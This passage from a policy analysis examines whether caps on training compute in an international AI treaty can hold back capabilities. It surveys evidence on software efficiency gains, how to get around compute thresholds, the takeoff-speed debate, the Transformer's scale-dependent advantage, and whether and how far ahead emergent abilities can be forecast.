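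Frontier progress also determines how capable the best lawful models become. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the most capable models improved by about 0.55 points a year, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that software alone would have added about 0.3 points a year with training compute held fixed. By their conversion between ability and task length, the length of the longest software task a model could complete would still have tripled every year, instead of growing more than sevenfold. A fixed cap would therefore have slowed AI progress considerably, but not come close to stopping it. This assumes that software research would have continued at the same pace, which Whitfill and colleagues would dispute, because in their model better software depends on more compute for experiments.

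### How often to check, and how far to lower the cap

If software efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, effective compute under a fixed cap grows by a factor of a^T over T years. The table applies this to two states that inspect each other. The last column shows how long the cap would take to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP if the states kept lowering it to cancel the gains. Both thresholds appear in a draft treaty on AI.

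| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute over six months | Longest gap between checks that holds growth to 2× | Time for the cap to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.3× | 17.7 months | 9.8 years |
| 3× | 1.7× | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 2.4× | 4.6 months | 2.6 years |
| 10× | 3.2× | 3.6 months | 2.0 years |
| 16× | 4.0× | 3.0 months | 1.7 years |
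| 60× | 7.7× | 2.0 months | 1.1 years |

Holding growth to a factor of two is arbitrary but fairly strict. On the scale from Ho and colleagues, doubling effective compute adds about 0.12 points of ability, which is what the best models were gaining every two and a half months. States that could tolerate a factor of four could wait twice as long between checks.

More frequent checks give the parties more chances to lower the cap, but they don't stop the erosion. If the two states with six-monthly inspections want effective compute, rather than physical compute, to grow by 20% between checks, they have to cut the cap each time by 31% if software improves by 3× a year, 62% at 10× and 85% at 60×. Leaders who had promised their companies steady growth might find these cuts hard to explain.

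Nobody knows the rate well enough to write such a schedule in advance. Anson Ho's interval of 2× to 50× a year implies that effective compute under a fixed cap would grow between 4-fold and 2,500-fold in two years. If the parties lower the cap to offset progress of 3× a year and the true rate is 10×, the permitted effective compute rises elevenfold in two years. If they offset 10× and the true rate is 3×, it falls to an eleventh, and both states lose useful models they had meant to allow.

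The parties could instead revise their estimate at each check. Ho and colleagues simulated how soon their scale would reveal a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and under moderately noisy conditions it took two to three months. The method also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. It also needs test results for the best models, which a state quietly making rapid progress would have good reason to withhold.

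A falling cap is also harder to enforce. With the chips in the earlier example, a cluster of 100 needs more than nine months to perform 10^24 operations but only about three days to perform 10^22. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, applies the range of 3× to 60× a year to a treaty of this kind and expects that the permitted size of a training run will have to fall and that inspectors will no longer be able to ignore small clusters. Barnett thinks governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling compute if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

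Existing law has not yet had to address this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and that some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10^26. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to single out the largest models, since training runs keep growing, but holding back a particular ability requires lowering the threshold as software improves.

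Growing stocks of chips shorten the time available for a response in much the same way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop advancing their AI but keep installing chips, so that compute doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later, the gap in ability is the same, but the follower has so much more compute that it would need less than six months. In this example, monitoring good enough to deter cheating stops being worth its cost after about 19 months, or about 32 months if the cost is halved. The numbers are illustrative, but software research that continued during the pause would presumably shorten these periods.

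### What a cap on training compute leaves out

A state can also make its AI more capable using methods that add little or nothing to the training compute of any single model. Estimates of software progress already reflect some of these methods, but the methods deserve separate attention because inspectors could detect only some of them.

One way around a limit on training compute is to let a model reason for longer when people use it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that rapid growth in this use of compute would derail regulation that relies on training thresholds. Long reasoning can be expensive, but Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. They attribute a factor of roughly 3 to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware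 and competition. At those rates, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost between $10 and $40 in two years.

Barnett replies that if dangerous abilities need a great deal of reasoning, they may be practical only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. This seems right for a state that wants to run thousands of copies of a model at once, but it's less convincing for a single copy. Barnett also notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few, and falling prices will steadily increase what those few chips can do.

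Another gap is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. A rule that counts only the final training run leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists distillation among several ways to stay under a legal threshold, along with fine-tuning an existing model (training it further) and expanding a small model into a larger one.

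Distillation requires somebody to have trained a larger model first. Anson Ho explains that if nobody has ever used more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but does not let anyone reach higher ones with the same 10^25. It therefore helps small evaders much more than it helps a leader trying to extend its lead. Distillation also may not explain most of the measured progress. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models to their data, their estimate fell from 6× a year to 5×, although companies say so little about their methods that nobody can be sure which models were distilled.

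Two things weaken this reassurance. If the parties lower the cap to keep up with software, older models will be larger than the new cap allows, and developers could use them to train new models that comply with it. A model can also learn from its own longer reasoning. Developers let it reason at length about a problem, keep the good answers, and train a model to reach them more quickly. The compute used to run one model thus produces training data for a better one, without a teacher above the cap.

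Developers can also improve the data itself. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. Gundlach thinks that much of the apparent gain from data comes from using it more sensibly, and that better quality alone contributed perhaps 2× to 4×. A chip inspector would not be able to detect either kind of improvement.

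Post-training makes the count even harder. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that training a model to reason often adds more ability per unit of compute than other kinds of post-training, and that tools such as web search make the finished model more capable. Total training compute is already a poor guide to which of two models is better. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

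A treaty could close some of these gaps by counting towards each new model's total the compute spent on any larger model used to train it, and the compute that generated its training data. Inspectors would need reliable records of what each data centre had done, but the American, European and British rules that Ansari reviews all rely on figures that companies report themselves. Even perfect records would not reveal data written by human experts or a better algorithm worked out on a whiteboard. To account for these, the parties would have to test the finished models or set the cap low enough to allow for improvements they cannot see.

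## Do discoveries in AI come in a few large lumps, and would a compute cap slow them?

Two states can keep lowering a compute cap to offset steady software progress, but they can't plan for a laboratory finding, between two inspections, one idea worth several years of that progress.

### Three forecasts

People who study the future of AI have argued about this question since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the Industrial Revolution. People would invent many technologies over decades, each making the next easier, and no single moment would matter very much. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a few hours to a few years.

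Hanson relies on research about innovation in general, which finds that most of the value usually comes from many small advances. He also proposed using citations to test whether AI is different. Bigger advances tend to get more citations, so if machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should have an unusually large share of the field's citations. Citations are distributed in much the same way in most fields, and Hanson expected the same of machine learning. He acknowledged that citations might reflect only an advance's rank within its field, not its size, but he thought this unlikely.

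Yudkowsky thinks that inventors often succeed by finding a "secret sauce". The Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, not a bigger version of one that had failed. In his view, the first AI to transform the world would likewise come from someone discovering how to make machines truly intelligent, not from a larger GPT-3. He also points to evolution, where the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second increase led to mathematics and nuclear weapons.

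Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later defended the gradualist side. He argues that before anyone builds a very useful machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse one that is still useful. He answers the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so it could leave easy improvements in those abilities unused for a very long time, but AI companies look hard for anything that makes their products more useful. Yudkowsky replied that humans weren't selected for building nuclear plants, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes turned out to be general enough to do it. He said a sufficiently general AI might surprise its makers in the same way.

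The gradual progress Christiano expected could still be very fast. World output now takes about 25 years to double. He predicted that it would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year, and he gave a probability of about a third that the one-year doubling would come first.

So far, AI progress has fitted Christiano's picture best. The length of software task that Anthropic's models could complete rose by fairly steady doublings, and most new models were recognisably developed from older ones. Yudkowsky's doubts about larger versions of GPT-3 look weaker than they did, because much of the progress since then has come from training similar models with more compute and better data. But his forecast was mainly about what happens after AI surpasses people at AI research, and smooth progress before that point does not refute it. Hanson expected the first human-level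 AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely. His view that progress comes from many small advances has held up better, though the history of the Transformer is evidence against it.

Christiano could be right about the technology and still fail his own economic test. World output has not yet doubled in any four-year period. If AI keeps improving several-fold a year while businesses and regulators take years to adopt it, the economy might go from ordinary growth to doubling in a year with no four-year doubling first. Yudkowsky made a similar point about self-driving cars, which governments can keep off the roads long after they work. Negotiators who rely on economic statistics could therefore get very little warning.

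### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. It measured each jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate of progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large. Computer chess made a jump of a little over five years in 2007.

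*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 case studies and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, of which 39 were large. Many of these depended on how one drew the earlier trend, or came from one event that affected several trends at once. Only ten events produced a large jump that clearly departed from the past, and each advanced some measure more than another century of the old trend would have.

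Some of the largest jumps in *AI Impacts*, a collection of the case studies, concern the time it took to send a short message across the Atlantic. The first telegraph cable, in 1858, equaled 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the second, in 1866, another 1,335. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, equaled 1,465. These numbers are large partly because ship speeds had been improving so slowly. The same improvement would equal fewer years of progress in a field that is already moving quickly, as AI is.

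Even ten events probably overstate how common such jumps are. AI Impacts (2015) warns that the researchers mostly investigated technologies where jumps looked likely, so their results give at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written before the count was complete, considers arguments that AI might be an exception and finds none of them convincing. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so whoever finds it would make all the progress at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and jumps have still been rare. Another is that developers can cheaply copy a finished AI thousands of times. But that is true of all software, and a new program normally replaces a slightly worse one that had already been copied just as widely.

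Technologies that start from nothing are a harder case. AI Impacts left out jumps from zero, because the first example of anything is an infinite improvement on having none. Those jumps may be the ones that matter for arms control, since a state would care a great deal about the first AI able to do something dangerous. AI Impacts answers that an important new ability should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already tracking, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems plausible for commerce, but it is less reassuring for a secret military project, which might not show up in any public measure until somebody used it.

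A threshold of ten years' progress is also far too high for a treaty. Two states that inspect each other every six months would see a two-year jump as four inspection periods of progress at once, but AI Impacts would not count it.

### How the Transformer's benefit arrived

The clearest lump in recent AI is the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The best language models before it were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once. This takes more arithmetic for long passages, but it suits chips that perform many operations in parallel.

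Estimates of how much the Transformer helped vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that its benefit was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of software progress at the rate the paper measured. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), uses the original translation tests and estimates a multiple of 20 to 50.

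Hans Gundlach and colleagues found out why a single number is hard to give. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained small LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes on the same web text. They recorded each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next word, and fitted the equation

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is the error that no model could avoid. A and α differ from one design to another. A larger α means that extra compute reduces the error faster, and α was 0.093 for the Transformer but only 0.067 for the LSTM.

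The Transformer is a scale-dependent innovation, a method whose benefit grows with training compute. To reach the same loss as a Transformer, an LSTM needs compute that grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as its compute to the power 0.39, so ten times the compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger. In the original version of the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3× as efficient as the LSTM at around 10^15 FLOP and 26× as efficient at around 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

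Most other improvements were small. The researchers removed them from a modern Transformer one at a time, and none was worth as much as 4×. All the changes they tested between an early Transformer and a modern one together were worth only about 1.3×.

The exception was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Kaplan scaling, from 2020, led them to train models that were too large on too little data, and the Chinchilla scaling laws corrected this in 2022. The two methods give similar results in small training runs, but the correction is worth roughly 10× in very large ones.

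Gundlach and colleagues then extended these results to the largest training runs of 2025, which they put at around 10^23 FLOP. They estimated a total gain of 21,400× over an LSTM. The Transformer accounts for 846× and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10×. Together they make up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributes about 2.5×.

This supports Yudkowsky on how discoveries happen, because two ideas produced most of the progress, but it supports Christiano on how their benefits arrive, which is gradually. Training compute was growing by about 4.2× a year, and at that pace the advantage of an unchanged Transformer over an unchanged LSTM grows by about 63% a year. A researcher who compared new models with old ones would see rapid software progress even if nobody had discovered anything since 2017. If two states had been raising a compute cap by 20% at a time,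 the same benefit would have arrived in small steps, since the Transformer's advantage grows by only about 7% per step.

The initial jump was still substantial. Extrapolating the same experiments back to 2017 levels of compute suggests an immediate gain of about 91×. A gain of that size would take about four years, or eight or nine six-month verification periods, at the 2.83× a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured, and nearly ten years at the 1.6× a year that Gundlach estimated separately for small models.

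### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

No one has trained an LSTM on anything like 10^23 FLOP. The experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP for the LSTMs and up to about 10^18 for the Transformers, so the headline figure depends on the trend line staying straight for at least another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the strength of scale dependence might change with scale.

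Small errors in the slope greatly change the estimate over that distance. In a version of the paper from November 2026, the total gain at 2023 compute levels is 3,360×. If the difference between the two slopes is 25% larger or smaller, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. That range assumes the measured performance at 10^16 FLOP is right. Without that assumption, the range is 17× to 2.16 million×.

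The conclusion that two changes dominate is better supported than the total because it held under all these variations. It could still be wrong if the LSTMs were badly set up. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and nobody has put comparable effort into large LSTMs. The experiments also measured only the error in predicting text and did not vary the training data.

Data may explain much of what is left. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12× more efficient, while better methods made it only 3.7× more efficient. The researchers do not dismiss the work on methods, because much of it kept large training runs from breaking down, which allowed companies to use more compute.

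The distribution of advances looks less extreme from inside a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that leading companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and once in a while 10×. A 10× improvement is worth about thirteen 1.2× improvements compounded. Steven Byrnes, who quotes Amodei in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that some of the gains Amodei counts come from better hardware.

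There has also been at least one large advance since the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching models to reason at length before answering was equivalent to a 10× increase in pre-training compute. At 3× a year, that would be about two years of progress.

### What a cap would have held back

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses these results to estimate what would have happened without growth in compute. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the efficiency gain over the LSTM would have been 155× by 2025 instead of 21,400×. Software efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of this slower progress would have come from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

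Forethought concludes that a strict cap on training runs would work better than the usual estimates of software progress imply, which weakens the case for also banning AI research.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives some support for this from experiments with small models of two sizes. Sanderson and colleagues distinguished innovations that help at any scale from those that mainly help with a lot of compute. Combined, the first kind made training up to 3.5× more efficient. The second kind made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. The 3.5× is close to the 3.7× for training methods in the data experiment, although the two studies tested different improvements. Both suggest that years of published work on methods would have made training only a few times more efficient for a state confined to small training runs.

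How far this applies to the future depends on why past innovations needed scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme model in which better algorithms eventually stop helping unless compute also grows. If T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, ability equals A × T until A reaches T. After that, ability stays at T² however much the algorithms improve, so in this model progress under a fixed compute cap eventually stops.

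But the same paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected more compute every year. A lasting cap would give them a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The slow past progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to progress under a cap, because hardly anyone with serious resources was trying to make progress that way.

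Better data also produces gains at fixed compute. The 12× improvement at 10^19 FLOP did not require larger training runs, and much of the work was filtering web pages. The benefit may be smaller for large models, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. The experimenters also warn that developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so far. Even so, if two states agreed to a compute cap, better data would probably erode the limit more steadily than new model designs would.

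Post-training is harder to judge because nobody has measured how its gains depend on scale as carefully as they have for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Forethought thinks it likely that training models to reason also works better at scale, since a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before developers can reward it for doing so. Epoch AI notes that AI improved over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew, which is some evidence against the view that progress mostly comes from scale.

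A rising cap creates a different problem, because discoveries whose benefits grow with scale become bigger the longer they are delayed. If nobody had thought of the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have been perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a good one 1,000 times. The first laboratory to try it would have gained in one step what actually took several years. Forethought applies this argument to *AI 2040*, which would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. As the runs grow, undiscovered methods become more valuable and easier to notice.

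Suppose a new method is worth a 3× increase in compute at 10^26 FLOP, and its advantage grows with scale at the same rate as the Transformer's. At 10^32 FLOP it would be worth more than 600×. The rate may not hold that far, but a growing advantage still matters for incremental restraint. Raising the cap in small steps can keep the gains gradual if both sides already know the method. If only one side knows it, or nobody discovers it for years, the eventual jump is much larger. A fixed cap prevents this growth, at least until the parties lift it.

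### What it costs to make a discovery

A cap on compute might also slow discovery, since researchers need compute to run experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that developers used to train Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

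The table gives a few of them, along with the time they would take on 100 hidden chips like those in the earlier example.

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 17 minutes |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run Transformers) | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 FLOP | 4 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 30 days |
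| DeepSeek's mixture of experts (using only part of the model for each word) | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 34 days |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several words at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 16 weeks |

Researchers could have made about half of the 36 innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

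The GPT-2 limit would have allowed the discovery of the Transformer but prevented that of the Chinchilla correction. The Transformer took very little compute to discover, and its inventors used a single machine with eight chips from 2016. A cap could still have limited how much anyone gained from it. Finding the Chinchilla correction required a series of large training runs. Byrnes suggests that it took so long partly for this reason and partly because the mistake mattered little until models were very large. Under a low cap, the correction would therefore have been nearly worthless anyway.

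Most of the nine innovations that used a negligible number of operations are ways to run the same calculation more efficiently across many chips. Researchers don't need to train a whole model to test such a method, but they may need hundreds of chips for a short time. A limit on hardware would block several of these innovations, and a laboratory that obeyed the limit would have little use for them anyway.

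Newer discoveries have taken far more compute. Excluding those that took a negligible amount, the compute used rose by about 2.5× a year, and seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, over a thousand times as much as the Transformer. If the trend continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research noticeably. But the trend may reflect how much compute researchers had more than how much they needed, since people with plenty of chips have little reason to limit the compute they use on experiments.

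Barnett's figures could understate or overstate how much compute the discoveries needed. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each discovery built on and later tests at larger scale, so the total was higher. But researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. The list also gives every innovation equal weight, though one of the 36 was worth hundreds of times more than most of the others, so "half of the innovations" could account for nearly all of the progress or hardly any, depending on which half.

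### DeepSeek under export controls

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of developers innovating with restricted hardware. Since 2022, the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, and DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market as a weaker version of the H100. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or slightly worse. Sanderson and colleagues treat the elevenfold difference as a rough measure of how much more efficient DeepSeek's methods were, but note that some people doubt the company's figures.

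The comparison shows that export controls did not keep a Chinese company away from the frontier, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a strict cap, because DeepSeek still had enough chips for millions of chip-hours of training. Its chief executive said that the company's main problem was the chip bans, not a lack of money. One of its most important methods, mixture of experts, also seems to work better at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a fixed gain of 2×, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found 20× at 10^20.

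DeepSeek's own research did not use especially little compute either. Barnett's list includes five DeepSeek innovations, and four of them took roughly 10^23 FLOP each. Export controls on the scale of those in force left enough compute for that kind of work. A treaty would have to cover very small clusters to stop it, because 100 chips could repeat any one of those experiments within two months.

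## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Developers can train a larger model with the same method as the last one and find that it does something the smaller one could not do at all. If this happens often, two states that raise a compute cap in small steps could still be badly surprised by the abilities that a single step produces.

### Jumps that depend on the scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and found dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models trained with 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

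Even a model's developers could misjudge what more compute would do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design but was trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat chance on the test.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Many tests give credit only if every part of an answer is right. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. Even if p rises smoothly, p^n can stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply.

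| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A score that counted wrong steps instead would show no jump. If each of n steps has an error rate of 1 − p, the average number of errors is n(1 − p), which falls in proportion to that rate.

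Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abilities appear suddenly by having GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only a completely correct answer counted, the models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly as they grew. When the same answers were scored by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. The researchers also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely.

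Wei and colleagues noticed that on six of their tasks, the probability models gave to the right answers increased with model size well before their scores began to rise. However, they could not predict from this at what size the scores would rise sharply.

### Jumps that remain

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the scoring argument fully dispelled emergence, and several later experiments support them.

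Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same data and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, every model did no better than random guessing until its training loss (its average error in predicting text) fell to about 2.2. For the two exams, they also measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, which has no all-or-nothing cut-off, and it also began to rise only after loss fell to about that level. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size.

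A threshold in loss is less alarming because scores climbed gradually once models had passed it. Many of the early examples of emergence also compared models that were far apart in scale. The two PaLM models on either side of the jump in the word-meaning test differed tenfold in training compute. A cap on training compute that rose by 20% at a time would take about 13 steps to cover that difference, and inspectors could test a new model at each step. They would probably have seen some of these abilities improve quickly over several steps rather than in a single jump.

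Chance can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times on addition, changing only the random numbers that each run starts from. They then tested the models on longer sums than any they had trained on. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models solving the problems well and others failing almost completely. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose fairly smoothly. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they would see a sudden jump if one model landed in the failing group and the next larger one landed in the successful group.

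Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They could not afford to train large ones from scratch, so they erased the final layers of existing models and retrained each model 80 times on a small amount of exam material. In a model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the runs again split into two groups. In a model three times larger, every run scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. The split remained when the researchers scored by loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

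This matters for a treaty because two states under the same cap may not get the same abilities. Suppose a training run at the cap has a 30% chance of producing some important ability, and each state does one run. There is a 9% chance that both get it, a 49% chance that neither does and a 42% chance that only one does. In that last case, one state jumps ahead without breaking the treaty, and this could happen even if both used identical methods. The other state could try again, but a large run takes months. Nobody knows how much chance matters in the largest models, but the experiments suggest it matters less as models grow.

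At least some sudden jumps in ability reflect a real change in the model. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied copies saved throughout the training of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all of those with 160 million parameters or more did. The ability appeared abruptly and at unpredictable moments, though earlier on average in larger models. It appeared when the model learned which earlier words to pay attention to. When the researchers put those attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, it could do most of the task too.

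### Forecasting an ability before it appears

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the workings of AI models, developers can predict a model's average loss before training it, but the same kind of forecast fails for individual abilities because they can change suddenly.

Even forecasting loss requires care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that researchers can use very small models to learn how loss falls with size, but only if they tune the models thoroughly. The team found no reliable pattern when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but found an accurate one with 256. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so an inspectorate could afford such experiments. But small errors grow when researchers extrapolate, and the forecast applies only to the training method they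 tested.

Forecasting scores from loss is harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, scores were noisy, fell as the models improved, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Ten of the tests also appeared in a second study, and three of those followed a different trend there, apparently because of details such as the number of answer choices. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identified one reason scores are hard to predict. Whether a model picks the right option depends partly on how much probability it gives to each wrong one, so a forecaster has to predict those probabilities too.

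Abilities that no existing model shows are the hardest to predict. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial solution. Training a weak model further on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a lower level of general training than it otherwise would, and more examples lower that level further. The researchers varied the number of examples and extrapolated back to almost none to estimate how much general training a model would need to acquire the ability without this extra training.

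They tried this on four tests, using models with 3 billion parameters to forecast the results of models with 7 and 13 billion. The forecasts were accurate for models trained with up to about 4 times as much compute on two of the tests, but only up to about twice as much on the other two. OpenAI has forecast a model's scores from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but only for abilities that had already begun to appear.

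A warning two to four times ahead in compute would cover several 20% increases in a cap, but better software also shortens the time it gives. If software efficiency grows 6× a year and the cap rises by 20% every six months, effective compute doubles in about four months and quadruples in about eight, so the warning would last roughly one inspection period. It would cover only abilities that the inspectors had thought of and collected examples for. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

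Inspectors might get a later but more precise warning during the training run. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random starting points and watched each for an internal pattern that normally comes before the ability to continue a repeated sequence. The pattern typically appeared 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the run. A drop in loss gave only 50 steps' warning, and by then the ability was already appearing. Howe then fixed the prediction rule before testing it on two new sets of ten models. The ability appeared within the predicted window in all ten models in the first set and nine in the second.

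If the same proportions held in a large training run, the alarm would go off about nine days before an ability that appeared on day 60. Howe also tested the alarm on an artificial language designed to mislead it, and the simple version went off in all ten models that could not acquire the ability. A stricter rule, which also required early signs in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms. So far the method applies only to very small models and to abilities whose internal precursor researchers already understand, which excludes almost everything a treaty would cover.

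### When a smooth rise crosses a line

Even if every sudden ability were an effect of how tests are scored, the policy problem would remain. A government wants to know whether an AI can carry out a cyberattack or finish a weapons project, and a half-finished attack or weapon may be useless. In that case, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Snell and colleagues make this point about policy in general.

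Suppose an attack has 100 steps that all have to work. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost never complete the attack, but one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in more than a third of its attempts. Inspectors who watched only for successful attacks would see almost none for years and then many at once. They would see the change coming if they measured accuracy per step. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore encouraging for forecasters, but the consequences can still be sudden.

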